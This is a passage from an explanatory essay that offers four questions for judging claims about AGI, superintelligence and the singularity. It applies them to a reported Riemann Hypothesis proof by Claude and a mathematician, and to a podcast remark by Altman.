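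Companies benefit from attention, and a vague claim is easier to defend than a precise one if it goes wrong, but this doesn't show that the speakers are insincere. They can believe a claim and still profit from it. People with nothing to sell also confuse these terms, and Barrat's fear of AI led him to agree with Altman. Asking speakers what they mean is more useful than guessing at their motives.

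### Four questions to ask about any claim

- **Which system?** It may be a released model, an internal one, a model with special software around it, or a team of people and machines.
- **Compared with whom?** Beating the median adult is very different from beating the best expert, and both are far easier than beating 10,000 experts working together.
- **On which tasks?** A claim about mathematics, coding or paid work isn't automatically a claim about nearly everything.
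- **What change in the world?** It might be faster economic growth, failed forecasts, AI research without people, or nothing that anyone outside a laboratory would notice.

For the Riemann Hypothesis, the system was Claude working with a mathematician, and the task was one proof. They are being compared with every mathematician who has attempted the problem since 1859. So far, the change is a result that other mathematicians can use if it holds up. That is a remarkable achievement, and it is much easier to understand from these answers than from an argument about whether the singularity has begun.

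Altman's podcast remark answers none of the questions clearly. The first three are about a system's abilities, and their answers help show whether a claim concerns AGI, ASI or something narrower. The fourth is about a singularity. If someone answers only the fourth, for example by saying that the economy will double every year, we still don't know whether their claim requires a machine more intelligent than a person.
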